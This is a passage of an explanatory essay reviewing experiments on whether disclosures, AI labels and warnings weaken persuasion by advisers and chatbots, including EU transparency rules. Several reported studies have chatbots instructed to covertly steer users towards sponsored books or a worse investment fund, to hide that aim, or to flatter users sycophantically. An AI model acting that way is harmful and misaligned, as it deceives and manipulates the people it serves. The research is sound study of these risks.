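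In the models of rational listening, this wouldn't matter, because an ideal listener would foresee the exaggeration and discount the advice by the right amount. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes several difficulties real listeners have. They have to judge how far a conflict of interest has swayed a particular adviser, and most people think of bias as deliberate corruption when it is often unconscious. They also make exceptions for people they know. Many patients accept that gifts from drug companies influence doctors, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected.

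People may find a number hard to ignore even when they know it is worthless. Cain describes an experiment by Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker, who asked people to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treat the result as a year. People then said whether Attila the Hun was defeated before or after that year, and guessed the actual date. Those with higher digits guessed later dates, though nobody could have thought the digits had anything to do with Attila. An adviser's figure has at least some connection with the truth, so it should be even harder to ignore.

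Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in 2011 that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. Such comparisons can help when a second opinion is easy to get, but someone who relies on a single source has nothing to compare it with.

Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires outside the laboratory. Advisers who mislead people may face complaints, professional sanctions or a damaged reputation, and some experiments suggest that such pressures reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is usually harder to see. Cain helped run the original experiments and is not a neutral judge, but the objection is reasonable, because it is easier to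 decide how far to trust an adviser caught lying than one known only to have a financial interest.

### Complying with advice one distrusts

Disclosure can also influence people who don't believe the advice at all. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked members of the public to choose between two lotteries, each with small prizes decided by a die roll. In a pilot study, 98 percent of people preferred lottery A. On average, participants would have paid about $30 for all of lottery A's prizes and about $11 for all of lottery B's.

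Each chooser received a recommendation from an adviser, a stranger who handed it over in person and watched them choose. Advisers with a conflict of interest could roll for a prize of their own only if the chooser picked B. In the disclosure group, they had to write this on the advice form and add that it was in their interest for the chooser to pick B. Choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they didn't need the adviser to tell them which was better.

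When advisers had no conflict of interest, 7 percent of choosers took the worse lottery. The table shows how many took it when advisers had a conflict. The second experiment used more valuable prizes, and the third compared disclosure by the adviser with a private note from the researchers.

| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser discloses | Private note discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (93 pairs) | 42% | 76% | – |
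| Second, higher stakes (62 pairs) | 30% | 75% | – |
| Third (72 pairs) | – | 75% | 53% |

Differences in the advisers' recommendations explain little of this. In the first experiment, 77 percent of advisers who did not disclose their conflict of interest recommended B, compared with 88 percent of those who did, and the difference could be due to chance. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, the proportion who followed the advice rose from 53 percent without disclosure to 81 percent with it.

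After a disclosure, these choosers trusted their advisers less and were less pleased with their choices. But they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable turning down the recommendation. Sah and colleagues compare the adviser to a beggar. When he discloses that he would benefit, it sounds like a request, and refusing it to his face is awkward.

The private note gave choosers the same information, but the adviser didn't know they had it. These choosers distrusted the advice about as much as the others did and felt less pressure to help the adviser. Still, about half of them took the worse lottery. That is no better than the 42 percent who did so with no disclosure in the first experiment, although the participants and prizes differed slightly. Other experiments in the series reduced the pressure by letting people choose in private or change their minds later.

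People would probably feel less of this obligation to a chatbot, because the effect depends on a person who will visibly lose something, and a chatbot has no use for a reward such as a coffee voucher. Users who think of a chatbot as a companion might still feel uncomfortable about disappointing it, and they could feel sorry for a small business it represents. But they can close the window without anyone watching, which should relieve much of the pressure.

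The same discomfort gives people a reason to avoid a persuader. Sah and colleagues point to people who cross the street to avoid a beggar, knowing that they would give if he asked. In a field experiment published in 2012, Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier left flyers at some homes announcing when a charity fundraiser would visit. The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When the flyer included a "do not disturb" box to tick, donations fell by 28 to 42 percent.

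This is rare evidence of people refusing to engage after a warning, which the laboratory studies of forewarning could not record. Some households expected to give in and preferred not to be asked, even if they didn't think the fundraiser was brilliant or dishonest. Most still behaved as they would have without the flyer, so the warning produced some refusal, but far less than the concealment claim requires.

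### Leaving is easier than discounting

Persuasion knowledge protects someone who keeps listening only if something makes her realise that she is facing persuasion, she has enough attention to spare to think about it, and she discounts the message by roughly the right amount. As an invented example, if half of an audience notices, 60 percent of those have the attention to spare, and half of those discount the message by about the right amount, only 15 percent of the audience is well protected. An audience that knows plenty about persuasion can therefore still be easy to persuade.

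A person who walks away from a persuader doesn't have to work out how biased it is or how it will respond to her suspicion. But she does have to recognise that it is trying to persuade her, and the low awareness of advertising labels suggests that many people won't, even when the persuader has technically disclosed its aim.

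## Telling people that a chatbot is an AI, or that it means to persuade them

The operator of a chatbot can tell people that it is an AI (identity disclosure) or that it is trying to persuade them (intent disclosure). European Union law has required identity disclosure since August 2026. In most experiments, knowing that the source is an AI has made little difference to how much people change their views, while warnings about its aims or bias have reduced the persuasive effect by roughly a quarter to a half.

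### Labels that name an AI as the author

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. They had in fact generated all the messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o and corrected the factual errors.

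Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 2 points in either direction. People who saw the human label moved 1 point more than those who saw the AI label, which could be due to chance. The labels had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

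These labels did give people new information. Without one, 31 percent thought an AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 95 percent believed the author was an AI, yet they changed their minds just as much. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the messages stayed persuasive because they relied on facts and logic, which tend to persuade people whoever the author is. The word "expert" in the label may also have offset some distrust of AI.

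Some earlier studies had found that people respond less favorably to messages attributed to an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that such ratings don't reliably show how much a message changes people's minds.

Labels have a larger effect on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, or 5 to 6 points in the congestion charge example. This makes sense, because a picture of a flooded street is good evidence of a flood only if someone photographed it, whereas an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whether a person or a machine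 wrote it.

### Conversations with an AI posing as a human

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to "an expert".

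Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. The deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45 percent later described their partner in terms that clearly meant a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

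The AI label did not make people more likely to drop out of the study either. About 43 percent of those who received it dropped out, compared with 48 percent of those who expected an expert.

A later experiment found that who people thought they were talking to had a large effect. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, recruited British and American adults with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory each of them held. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable.

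Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew their partner was an AI and by 13 among those who thought it was human. Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite, thinking people would feel less judged by a machine. Instead, participants rated the AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

Part of this gap may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of their group. If those 87 had moved 7 points, like the people who knew about the AI, the whole group's average would have been about 11 points. If they had not moved at all, it would have been about 9, and most of the gap would have disappeared.

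Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may care more about who is advising them when the subject is their health, and they may have become warier of chatbots in general. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

Both experiments compared an honest AI label with a false claim or suggestion that the source was human. They therefore measure how much influence a persuader gains by posing as a person, which could be more than it would lose by labelling a chatbot that everyone already knows is an AI.

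### Adding the chatbot's purpose and instructions

In the last week of July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr directly measured the effect of labelling a chatbot. Each of their 1,500 British participants discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so that there would be a sizeable effect for a disclosure to reduce. The chatbot relied on facts and evidence, and was not told which disclosure a participant had seen.

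People in the two disclosure groups had to keep a card on screen for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner stayed visible throughout. The table shows the main results, with the three ratings adjusted for people's initial views.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's side, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
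| Share who knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Felt that it tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Anger (1–7) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Share who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label alone changed persuasion by less than a tenth of a point after adjustment for initial views and the policy discussed, and the data rule out an effect much larger than 2 points in either direction. This is probably because nearly everyone who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost 30 percent of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

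The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by about 7 points, or slightly more than half. The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies, with no sign that it depended on whether people initially supported the policy. About a fifth of the people who saw this disclosure did not recall it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of about 8.6 points among those who took it in.

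The other ratings suggest that people resisted by arguing back, as in the older forewarning experiments, rather than out of anger. Anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group, and the small difference between the two disclosure groups could be due to chance. Reactance is usually measured by combining anger with negative thoughts, and by that measure it was weak at most. But participants reported their counterarguing after giving their final opinions, so the experiment can't show that it caused the resistance.

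People who read that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to hide this goal still leaned towards thinking that it had not tried to manipulate them. Their average rating for manipulation was 3.2 on a scale where 4 is neutral. They judged the campaign behind the chatbot somewhat more harshly than people who saw only the AI label, finding its methods less acceptable and supporting stronger penalties.

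### A general warning about AI persuasion

Few persuaders would volunteer the instructions they gave a chatbot. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a warning that doesn't need the persuader's cooperation, and reported the results in September 2026 in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants read that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. They also read that models can mislead by mistake or because someone has prompted them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

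In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by an estimated 48 percent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 percent.

That figure is less secure than its range suggests. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then pooled the percentages. When they pooled the reductions in points instead, the average was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among unwarned people. The two averages weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, so a quarter isn't a better estimate than a half. The warning clearly helped, but the estimated size of the benefit depends a good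 deal on the method of pooling.

The second experiment also tested the more specific warning, which named the side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the extra information is useless. Judging from the reported test, the specific warning could plausibly have reduced opinion change by up to about 3 points more than the general one.

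The warning did not make people noticeably more suspicious of AI in general. Their trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 compared with unwarned people. This difference could be due to chance, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. People seem to have applied the warning to the political argument in front of them without concluding that chatbots are useless for other things.

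### Accusations of political bias

A warning can also come from someone who wants people to distrust an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested such warnings in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

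Before the chat, some Republicans read that the model's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger version of the message also described political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder accusation, a 23 percent reduction in persuasion, and by 0.86 points after the stronger one, a 28 percent reduction. Among people who had initially held the belief strongly, 34 percent of those given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22 percent of those given the stronger accusation.

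The transcripts suggest that people did not stop making an effort once they thought the chatbot was biased, a possibility DiGiuseppe and Robison had considered. People who read the stronger accusation wrote more than the control group, and their messages were more argumentative.

A fourth group read a more even-handed notice, which had no detectable effect. According to DiGiuseppe and Robison, it said that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies work to reduce bias, and that people should treat the answers as helpful but not definitive.

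### Why a warning about aims does more

Neither the even-handed notice nor Orchinik and Rand's general warning described what the particular chatbot would argue. But Orchinik and Rand told people that someone might be using the AI to push a view, whereas people who saw the notice were assured that the chatbot's makers were trying to keep it balanced. This may be why only one of the two worked, although the topics and measures also differed.

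The same distinction could explain why labelling a source as an AI has so little effect. A chatbot can be an honest tutor or a campaigner, and the label doesn't help people tell which it is. In terms of Bayes' rule, the label barely changes the probability that the source would make a convincing case for something false. Learning that the chatbot has been instructed to support one side raises that probability, because it would have argued for that side whatever the evidence.

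Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants therefore had a good reason to discount what the chatbot told them, even though an automated check rated 95.7 percent of its 12,681 factual claims as accurate. A chatbot told to support a policy will mention the facts that favour the policy and play down the others. A careful listener should give such a selection less weight, as Milgrom's buyer does with the facts a salesman chooses to mention. It is harder to say whether participants should have discounted the chatbot's claims by half, because that depends on what it left out.

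The bias experiment gives less reason to think that people discount sensibly. Republicans and Democrats received opposite accusations about the same model, and at most one of these could have been right about its overall slant. Yet the amount by which the accusations reduced persuasion did not differ significantly between the parties, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference. The chatbot was also defending views that most academic economists hold, so the accusations helped people keep beliefs that were probably wrong.

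The main risk of using warnings as a protection is that they may weaken honest persuasion too. A government that openly uses a chatbot to explain vaccine safety would presumably lose influence just as a dishonest campaign would. None of these three experiments compared a warning's effect on good and bad arguments, so they can't show whether it improves people's judgement or just makes them more suspicious, as some inoculation games do. Orchinik and Rand take the small change in trust as a sign that their warning was at least somewhat targeted, but they call for tests with AI persuasion that benefits people.

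### Resisting without leaving

Most people who were warned in these experiments stayed, and in two of the experiments they argued more than unwarned people did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr allowed up to six rounds of chat. People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than people who saw none (3.4 compared with 3.0 on average), because they knew the chatbot was trying to change their minds and argued back.

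The requirement to chat limits what this study can show. Someone who would ordinarily have closed the window at once had to complete the first two rounds or leave the study, and paid participants have a reason to finish.

A few people left after seeing a disclosure or warning. Of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card, 5 who saw the AI label and 10 who saw the intent disclosure dropped out before the chat began. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 percent of people failed to finish after random assignment without a warning, compared with 10.3 percent with the general warning and 11.6 percent with the specific one. The difference between no warning and the specific warning is close to statistical significance. If it is real, the specific warning led about 4 in every 100 people to leave, which supports a very weak form of the claim that people would refuse to engage, among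 people with a reason to stay.

Warnings might also reduce later engagement. In the bias experiment, people who read the stronger accusation were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, and trusted chatbots slightly less. But DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people about their intentions and did not check whether they later used chatbots less.

None of the warnings told people how often the chatbot changed people's minds. Adding this information might strengthen a warning, or it might weaken it by leading people to agree early, as happened in some older forewarning experiments.

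All three experiments on warnings also measured opinions immediately after a single short conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a disclosure may have less effect as people get used to it, and advertising labels seem to have become less damaging to brands over time. The result may not extend far beyond political argument, since warnings have done little in some other settings, including shopping.

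### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains four duties of disclosure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, set them out as follows:

- Companies that provide chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI.
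- Companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can identify it as artificial.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or to categorise people by biometric data must inform the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes, or to write published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose this. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

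People must be told clearly that a chatbot is an AI, no later than their first interaction with it. This duty corresponds to the AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. It does not apply when it is already obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes this as what a reasonably well-informed and observant person would notice. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the exception narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

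None of the four duties requires disclosing an intent to persuade. Under Article 50 alone, a campaign could clearly label its chatbot as an AI and still instruct it to hide that it is trying to persuade people.

The Commission hopes that these rules will reduce impersonation, fraud and "manipulation at scale", among other harms. They have a reasonable chance of reducing impersonation. If Ballot and colleagues are right, a chatbot arguing about health can gain a lot by passing as a human, and a clear label removes that advantage. But a label will probably do little about manipulation by a chatbot that everyone already knows is a chatbot.

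Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a European regulation on political advertising. It requires advertisers to label political advertisements, name the sponsors, and explain any targeting based on personal data. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require campaigns to disclose what they have told a chatbot to argue for.

A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are meant to persuade would be harder to enforce than one requiring an AI label. Regulators can usually tell whether a system is an AI, but its aims depend on instructions that a campaign can keep private, change at any time or describe falsely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The rule would also have to apply to different people, because Article 50 makes the company that provides a chatbot responsible for revealing that it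 is an AI, but often only the customer who writes the instructions knows what the chatbot is meant to achieve.

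## Warnings that changed little: shopping, money, flattery and writing help

In political conversations, people who learned about a chatbot's aims or supposed bias were clearly harder to persuade. Similar warnings have had much less effect when an AI was helping people choose a book or an investment fund, taking their side in a quarrel, or finishing their sentences as they wrote.

### Sponsored books

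In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who read e-books pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest asked a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

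One version of the chatbot also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three versions had instructions to steer people strongly towards the sponsored books:

- The first was never to mention sponsorship or its intent to persuade.
- The second had the same orders and also had to avoid raising suspicion.
- The third was open. Participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each one.

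Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book | Kept it after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot, no warning | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
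| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| Persuasive chatbot, hiding its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Persuasion had raised that share by about 34 points over the neutral chatbot, so the warning and labels removed roughly a sixth of the effect, though the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to a little over a third. The comparison is also less reliable because the unwarned group took part in January and the warned group in February.

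The openly sponsored chatbot barely changed its sales pitch. It occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers in an earlier experiment similarly took a blogger's conflict of interest as a sign of expertise.

Hiding its intent reduced the chatbot's influence far more than the warning did. When hiding their intent, the models tailored their praise to the customer less often and described the other books more fully. Fewer people noticed any bias, and only 9.5 percent passed a stricter test that also required naming the right books, compared with 17.9 percent of the unwarned group and 35.1 percent of the warned one. But the chatbot that disclosed its purpose and pushed hard sold sponsored books to 15 more people in every hundred than the one that hid its purpose.

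But customers had little reason to resist. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. Most people also cared little about which book they got: about two thirds took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. A warned customer who chooses a sponsored book because it sounds good isn't necessarily making a mistake.

### A bank's chatbot and two index funds

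In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) studied a choice that had a right answer. In each of six periods, investors received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into a fictional share index. They then chose between two funds that tracked the index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

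For someone investing all 100 units, the first fund invests 98 and pays out 91 percent of their final value, which comes to 89.2 units if the index stays flat. The second invests 94 and pays out 97 percent, which comes to 91.2. The index affects both funds equally, so the second is better however the index performs. For anyone investing 66 units or less, the first is better.

A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini was instructed to steer investors subtly towards one of the funds, chosen at random, and never to admit it. It was introduced to some investors only as an AI adviser. Others were told that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive "a bonus payment, the size of which depends on your choice of fund provider". They were not told which fund earned the bonus. Investors in two further groups received a similar disclosure and talked to human advisers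 who earned a commission.

The table shows how many investors chose the better fund. Without any advice, 63.7 percent did.

| Adviser | When promoting the worse fund | When promoting the better fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral framing | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Chatbot, bank's interest disclosed | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 48.8% | 80.1% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 38.4% | 82.2% |

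The gap between the two columns measures how strongly each adviser pulled investors towards its fund. It was 53 points for the neutral chatbot and 55 for the bank's. The results rule out the disclosure reducing the gap by much more than 7 points, which is far less than half. But the chatbot with the disclosure was also the one provided by a bank. If some people trusted it more for that reason, that could have cancelled out their suspicion of the bonus.

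The money at stake was also very small. Under the experiment's rules, choosing the worse fund could cost an investor at most about 13 pence, although few investors could easily have worked that out.

These results suggest that the average investor would have chosen about as well by refusing to talk to the bank's chatbot. The chatbot promoted the better and worse funds about equally often, and averaging the two cases gives 63 percent correct choices, almost the same as with no advice.

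The average combines investors who fared very differently. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7 percent chose correctly without advice. With the bank's chatbot, 93.3 percent did when it promoted the right fund and only 47.9 percent when it promoted the wrong one, so this group would have done better to refuse. Among those who invested less, only 28.1 percent chose correctly without advice, compared with 85.6 percent when the chatbot promoted the right fund and 18.9 percent when it promoted the wrong one, so on average they gained by listening. Those who invested more may not have been much wiser. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people simply pick the fund with the lower management fee, which happened to be right for large investments. Investors can't easily tell which group they belong to, so they can't easily judge whether to refuse the chatbot's advice.

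### Flattery

Researchers call chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when the users are wrong, *sycophancy*. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, such as a time they had excluded someone. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Each person sent it eight messages.

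A quarter of the participants saw no banner above the chat. The others saw one of three:

- an AI label, "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- a flattery warning, which identified the chatbot as AI and added that "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the same flattery warning, followed by a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot less, find it less objective and feel less likely to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. People who saw these warnings were slightly less sure that they had been in the right, by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and their willingness to apologise or make amends barely changed, but none of the effects on these two measures was statistically distinguishable from zero.

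Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. The contrast is less sharp than that, because an effect of 0.09 isn't much smaller than one of 0.11. The researchers had planned to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Three of the four results for the flattery warnings don't meet that standard, so they are inconclusive. The experiment also had no group that talked to a chatbot without flattery, so it's impossible to calculate what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed.

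Related work supports the conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

Knowing that a chatbot might flatter them may not protect even people who reason perfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic, and who interprets every reply by Bayes' rule. If the chatbot flatters too much, the user soon notices that its answers follow the user's own opinions and becomes sceptical. A chatbot that flatters less is harder to detect and can still make some users increasingly confident in something false. This is compatible with Good's theorem, which concerns what listeners can expect on average, so some can still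 be unlucky.

### Suggestions while writing

An AI can also influence people without addressing them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

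Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings could prevent this. They gave people biased autocomplete suggestions on social issues, and warned some about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. The later warning could work only if people could recognise the influence after writing and undo it. They apparently could not, just as the people in the Attila experiment could not disregard a number they knew was meaningless.

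*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such tools, offers an explanation. The interface draws the writer's attention to each suggestion, which is easy to accept, and the writer still feels in control. The writer then adapts the text to their own tone and experience, so the AI's framing of the subject becomes part of their own reasoning. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove this is what changes people's attitudes. If it is, resisting the AI would mean disagreeing with something that feels like one's own idea.

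### Advertisements matched to personality

Carrella and colleagues found that political advertisements matched to a reader's personality, a practice called microtargeting, keep their advantage over unmatched ones even when a popup warns of possible targeting. Their three studies compared both kinds of advertisement with and without the popup.

The advantage was small to begin with. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, earlier work by three of the same researchers, estimates that replacing a typical advertisement with a perfectly matched one would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. That could decide a close election, but even a warning that removed the whole advantage would have a small effect, and a study would need to be very large to detect a partial reduction.

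The popup also gave people only a weak reason to change their minds. An advertisement that suits an anxious reader may contain the same facts as one that suits a cheerful reader. People who find out that a campaign chose the wording to fit their personality have reason to be wary of the tone, but they learn little about whether the facts are true.

### Comparing the explanations

Vagueness may well explain why the warning changed little in the fund experiment, where investors knew that the bank had an interest but not which fund served it. It can't explain the book experiment, where every sponsored book had its own label and the labels still largely failed. Orchinik and Rand's general warning about political chatbots succeeded despite being vague, and it worked about as well as one that named the chatbot's side.

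**People did not recognise the tactic in their own conversation.** The best evidence comes from the books. Even with the warning and labels, 60 percent of people reported no bias. When the researchers later explained the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by 5 points in both the warned and unwarned groups, which suggests that the explanation was new to the warned people too.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. The warning raised the share who noticed bias by 17.6 percentage points. Suppose each of these extra people became as hard to steer as a customer of the neutral chatbot, and the warning did nothing for anyone else. The share choosing sponsored books would then have fallen by 17.6 percent of the 34-point gap between this chatbot and the neutral one, or about 6 points. The actual fall was 5.7 points. So the warning may have worked well for the people who applied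 it to their own conversation, but had little effect overall because most people didn't. The match could also be a coincidence, since the 5.7-point estimate is so uncertain.

The same explanation could apply to flattery. In the political experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the intent disclosure raised people's awareness of the attempt to persuade them by 0.49 standard deviations and reduced persuasion by 0.25. The flattery warnings changed people's perceptions by less than 0.2, so one would expect them to affect influence much less too. A one-line banner may be a weaker warning than a card showing the chatbot's instructions. The comparison is loose because the experiments asked different questions about perception.

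**Flattery and autocomplete influence people without making an argument.** People who received political warnings argued back, but here they had nothing to rebut. Ibrahim and colleagues cite older research in which flattery worked even on people who recognised it as insincere. In their own experiment, the warnings made people trust the chatbot less but feel no less understood or cared for by it.

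Some of the book chatbots' influence was also of this kind. The strongest predictors of a customer choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and unenthusiastic descriptions of them. A customer can question praise for one book but may not realise that the chatbot undersold another. These are only correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. This explanation also doesn't fit the funds, where the chatbot relied on ordinary reasons. About 91 percent of the AI conversations discussed the fees, and the disclosure still made no difference.

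**People had no better source at hand.** Knowing that advice is biased doesn't tell people what to choose instead. The researchers asked the book buyers not to look anything up, and most fund investors would have struggled to compare the fees. This fits the finding that people discount a biased human adviser better when they can compare the advice with an unbiased opinion. However, the larger investors usually chose correctly on their own, yet the bank's chatbot led about half of them to the wrong fund. People describing their own quarrels also knew far more about what had happened than the chatbot did.

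Warnings may also have changed little because people had no opposing opinion to defend. In the older forewarning experiments, warnings protected people who cared about the topic and did almost nothing for those who didn't. Someone choosing between five unfamiliar books has no position to defend. A flatterer supports what a person already believes, so a warning that makes people defend their views could even help the flatterer. Marvel and Ju's labels failed against flattery even in political discussions, which suggests that politics itself doesn't make warnings effective.

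However, if warnings worked only by making people defend an opposing view, the intent disclosure should have done little for people who already agreed with the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that its effect depended on whether people had initially supported the policy. The writing-help results also fit this explanation poorly, since many people presumably had their own opinions about the social issues, and the warnings still failed.

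The experiments can therefore rule out vagueness and the lack of a better source as complete explanations, but they can't separate a failure to recognise the tactic from influence that contains no argument to rebut. Either would make a flattery warning fail, and no experiment has varied one while holding the other constant. An experiment could do this by giving everyone the same warning about the same chatbot, randomly assigning the chatbot to argue or to flatter, and pointing out each attempt to half of the participants as it happens. If people still gave in to flattery that had just been pointed out to them, a failure to recognise it would not explain why the warning failed.

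## Whether a strong AI persuader needs a model of its target

Part of the concealment claim is that a strong AI persuader needs a model of its target. Researchers can test this. If it is true, an AI with data about a person should be far more persuasive than the same AI without the data, and an AI that knows nothing about its audience should not be a strong persuader.

### What personal data adds

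The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The models argued for 707 positions on political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

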